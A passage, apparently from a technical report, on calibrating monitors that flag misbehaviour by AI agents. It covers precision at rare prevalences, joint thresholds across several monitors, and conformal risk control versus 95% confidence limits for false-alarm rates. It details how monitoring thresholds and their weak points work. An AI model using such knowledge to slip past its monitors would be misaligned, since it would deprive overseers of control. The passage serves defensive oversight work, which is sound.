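The last row is the partial area under the ROC curve, divided by the width of the range. The two monitors differ clearly on this measure but not on AUROC. Measuring it requires a large test set, because a single false alarm in 150 harmless cases is already a false-positive rate of 0.67%.

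Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, recommend plotting precision against recall instead of using a ROC curve. They show with simulated classifiers that as positive cases become rarer, the precision–recall curve drops but the ROC curve looks the same. The precision–recall curve therefore shows false alarms that are hard to see at the left edge of a ROC plot.

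However, a precision–recall curve applies only at the prevalence of its test set. A developer can instead measure recall and the false-positive rate, then calculate precision at several stated prevalences. The table shows this calculation for Dong's combination of a validator and a model, which caught 80% of the faulty samples and flagged 2.9% of the clean ones (95% interval 0.7% to 5.7%).

| Prevalence | Precision | Range from the interval for f |
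|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 12% to 54% |
| 0.1% | 2.7% | 1.4% to 10% |
| 0.01% | 0.28% | 0.14% to 1.1% |

The third column matters as much as the second. At each prevalence, the test results are consistent with a wide range of reviewer workloads. The true range is probably wider, since Dong found that intervals for small rates tend to be too narrow.

### Setting the thresholds together

Dividing the permitted false-positive rate among the monitors, as in the Bonferroni correction, can leave part of it unused. If five monitors with equal shares always raised false alarms on the same cases, their combined false-positive rate would be only a fifth of the permitted rate.

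Setting the thresholds jointly avoids this waste. The developer first decides how strict each monitor should be relative to the others, for example by converting its scores to percentiles on one set of harmless cases. The developer then runs all the monitors on a second set, records the most suspicious percentile any monitor gives each case, and chooses a single cut-off that keeps the union's false alarms within the limit. The data already reflect any overlap between the monitors, so the developer doesn't have to estimate it.

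The remaining question is how much to allow for chance. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested two answers on individual monitors. The first is conformal risk control, a method of choosing a threshold from past cases that limits the average error on new ones. If k of n harmless cases set off a false alarm and the permitted rate is ε, it chooses the most permissive threshold for which:

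(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

The formula adds one imaginary case and counts it as a false alarm, to allow for the next, unseen case. With n harmless cases, the method can't support a limit below 1/(n + 1), even if there are no false alarms. A limit of 0.01% therefore requires at least 9,999 harmless cases.

This guarantee holds on average over many possible sets of past cases, so an unlucky developer's false-positive rate could still exceed ε. The second method requires an upper confidence limit on the false-positive rate to be below ε. The table compares the two methods for ε = 0.01%, using an exact 95% confidence limit.

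| Harmless cases | False alarms allowed, average guarantee | False alarms allowed, 95% guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | Not enough data |
| 30,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 9 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 99 | 83 |

The stricter guarantee lowers recall a lot when data is scarce but very little when it is plentiful, so a company that can run its monitors on a million transcripts has little reason to accept the weaker guarantee.

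Schirmer and colleagues applied both methods to monitors that score a model's output step by step and raise an alarm as soon as any score crosses the threshold, which is an OR rule over steps. Because they counted false alarms per finished output, the threshold automatically allowed for the number of steps. In tests on mathematical solutions and harmful conversations, both methods kept false alarms within the chosen limits. They also performed about as well as a more complicated sequential test and raised alarms earlier.

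Those limits ranged from 5% to 50%, far above what a monitor for rare misbehaviour could use. The mathematics is the same at lower rates, but recall may fall. Recall already depended heavily on the quality of the scores. At a false-positive rate of about 30%, a dedicated checking model caught over 90% of wrong solutions, while the generating model's own confidence caught about 50%.

The same method can limit misses. With nine harmful cases, a developer could guarantee an average miss rate of at most 10% by setting the threshold loose enough to flag all nine, but would have to accept however many false alarms that threshold produces. The guarantee also requires the test cases to come from the same distribution as future ones, which is a reasonable assumption for harmless traffic collected last week but not for synthetic attacks.

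A company may want separate limits for different kinds of traffic, such as coding and ordinary conversation. It can meet every limit with a single threshold by calculating a threshold for each kind of traffic and using the strictest. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) gives a method that can allow a less strict threshold while still meeting every limit. *MultiRisk* (2025) sets several thresholds one after another, each with its own limit.

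Developers can undo these guarantees by trying many combinations of thresholds on the same harmless cases and keeping the one that looks best, because its low false alarm count will be partly due to luck. Developers should choose the monitors and their relative strictness on one set of data and calibrate on another. They should recalibrate when the traffic changes, for example after a new model replaces the agents' current one.
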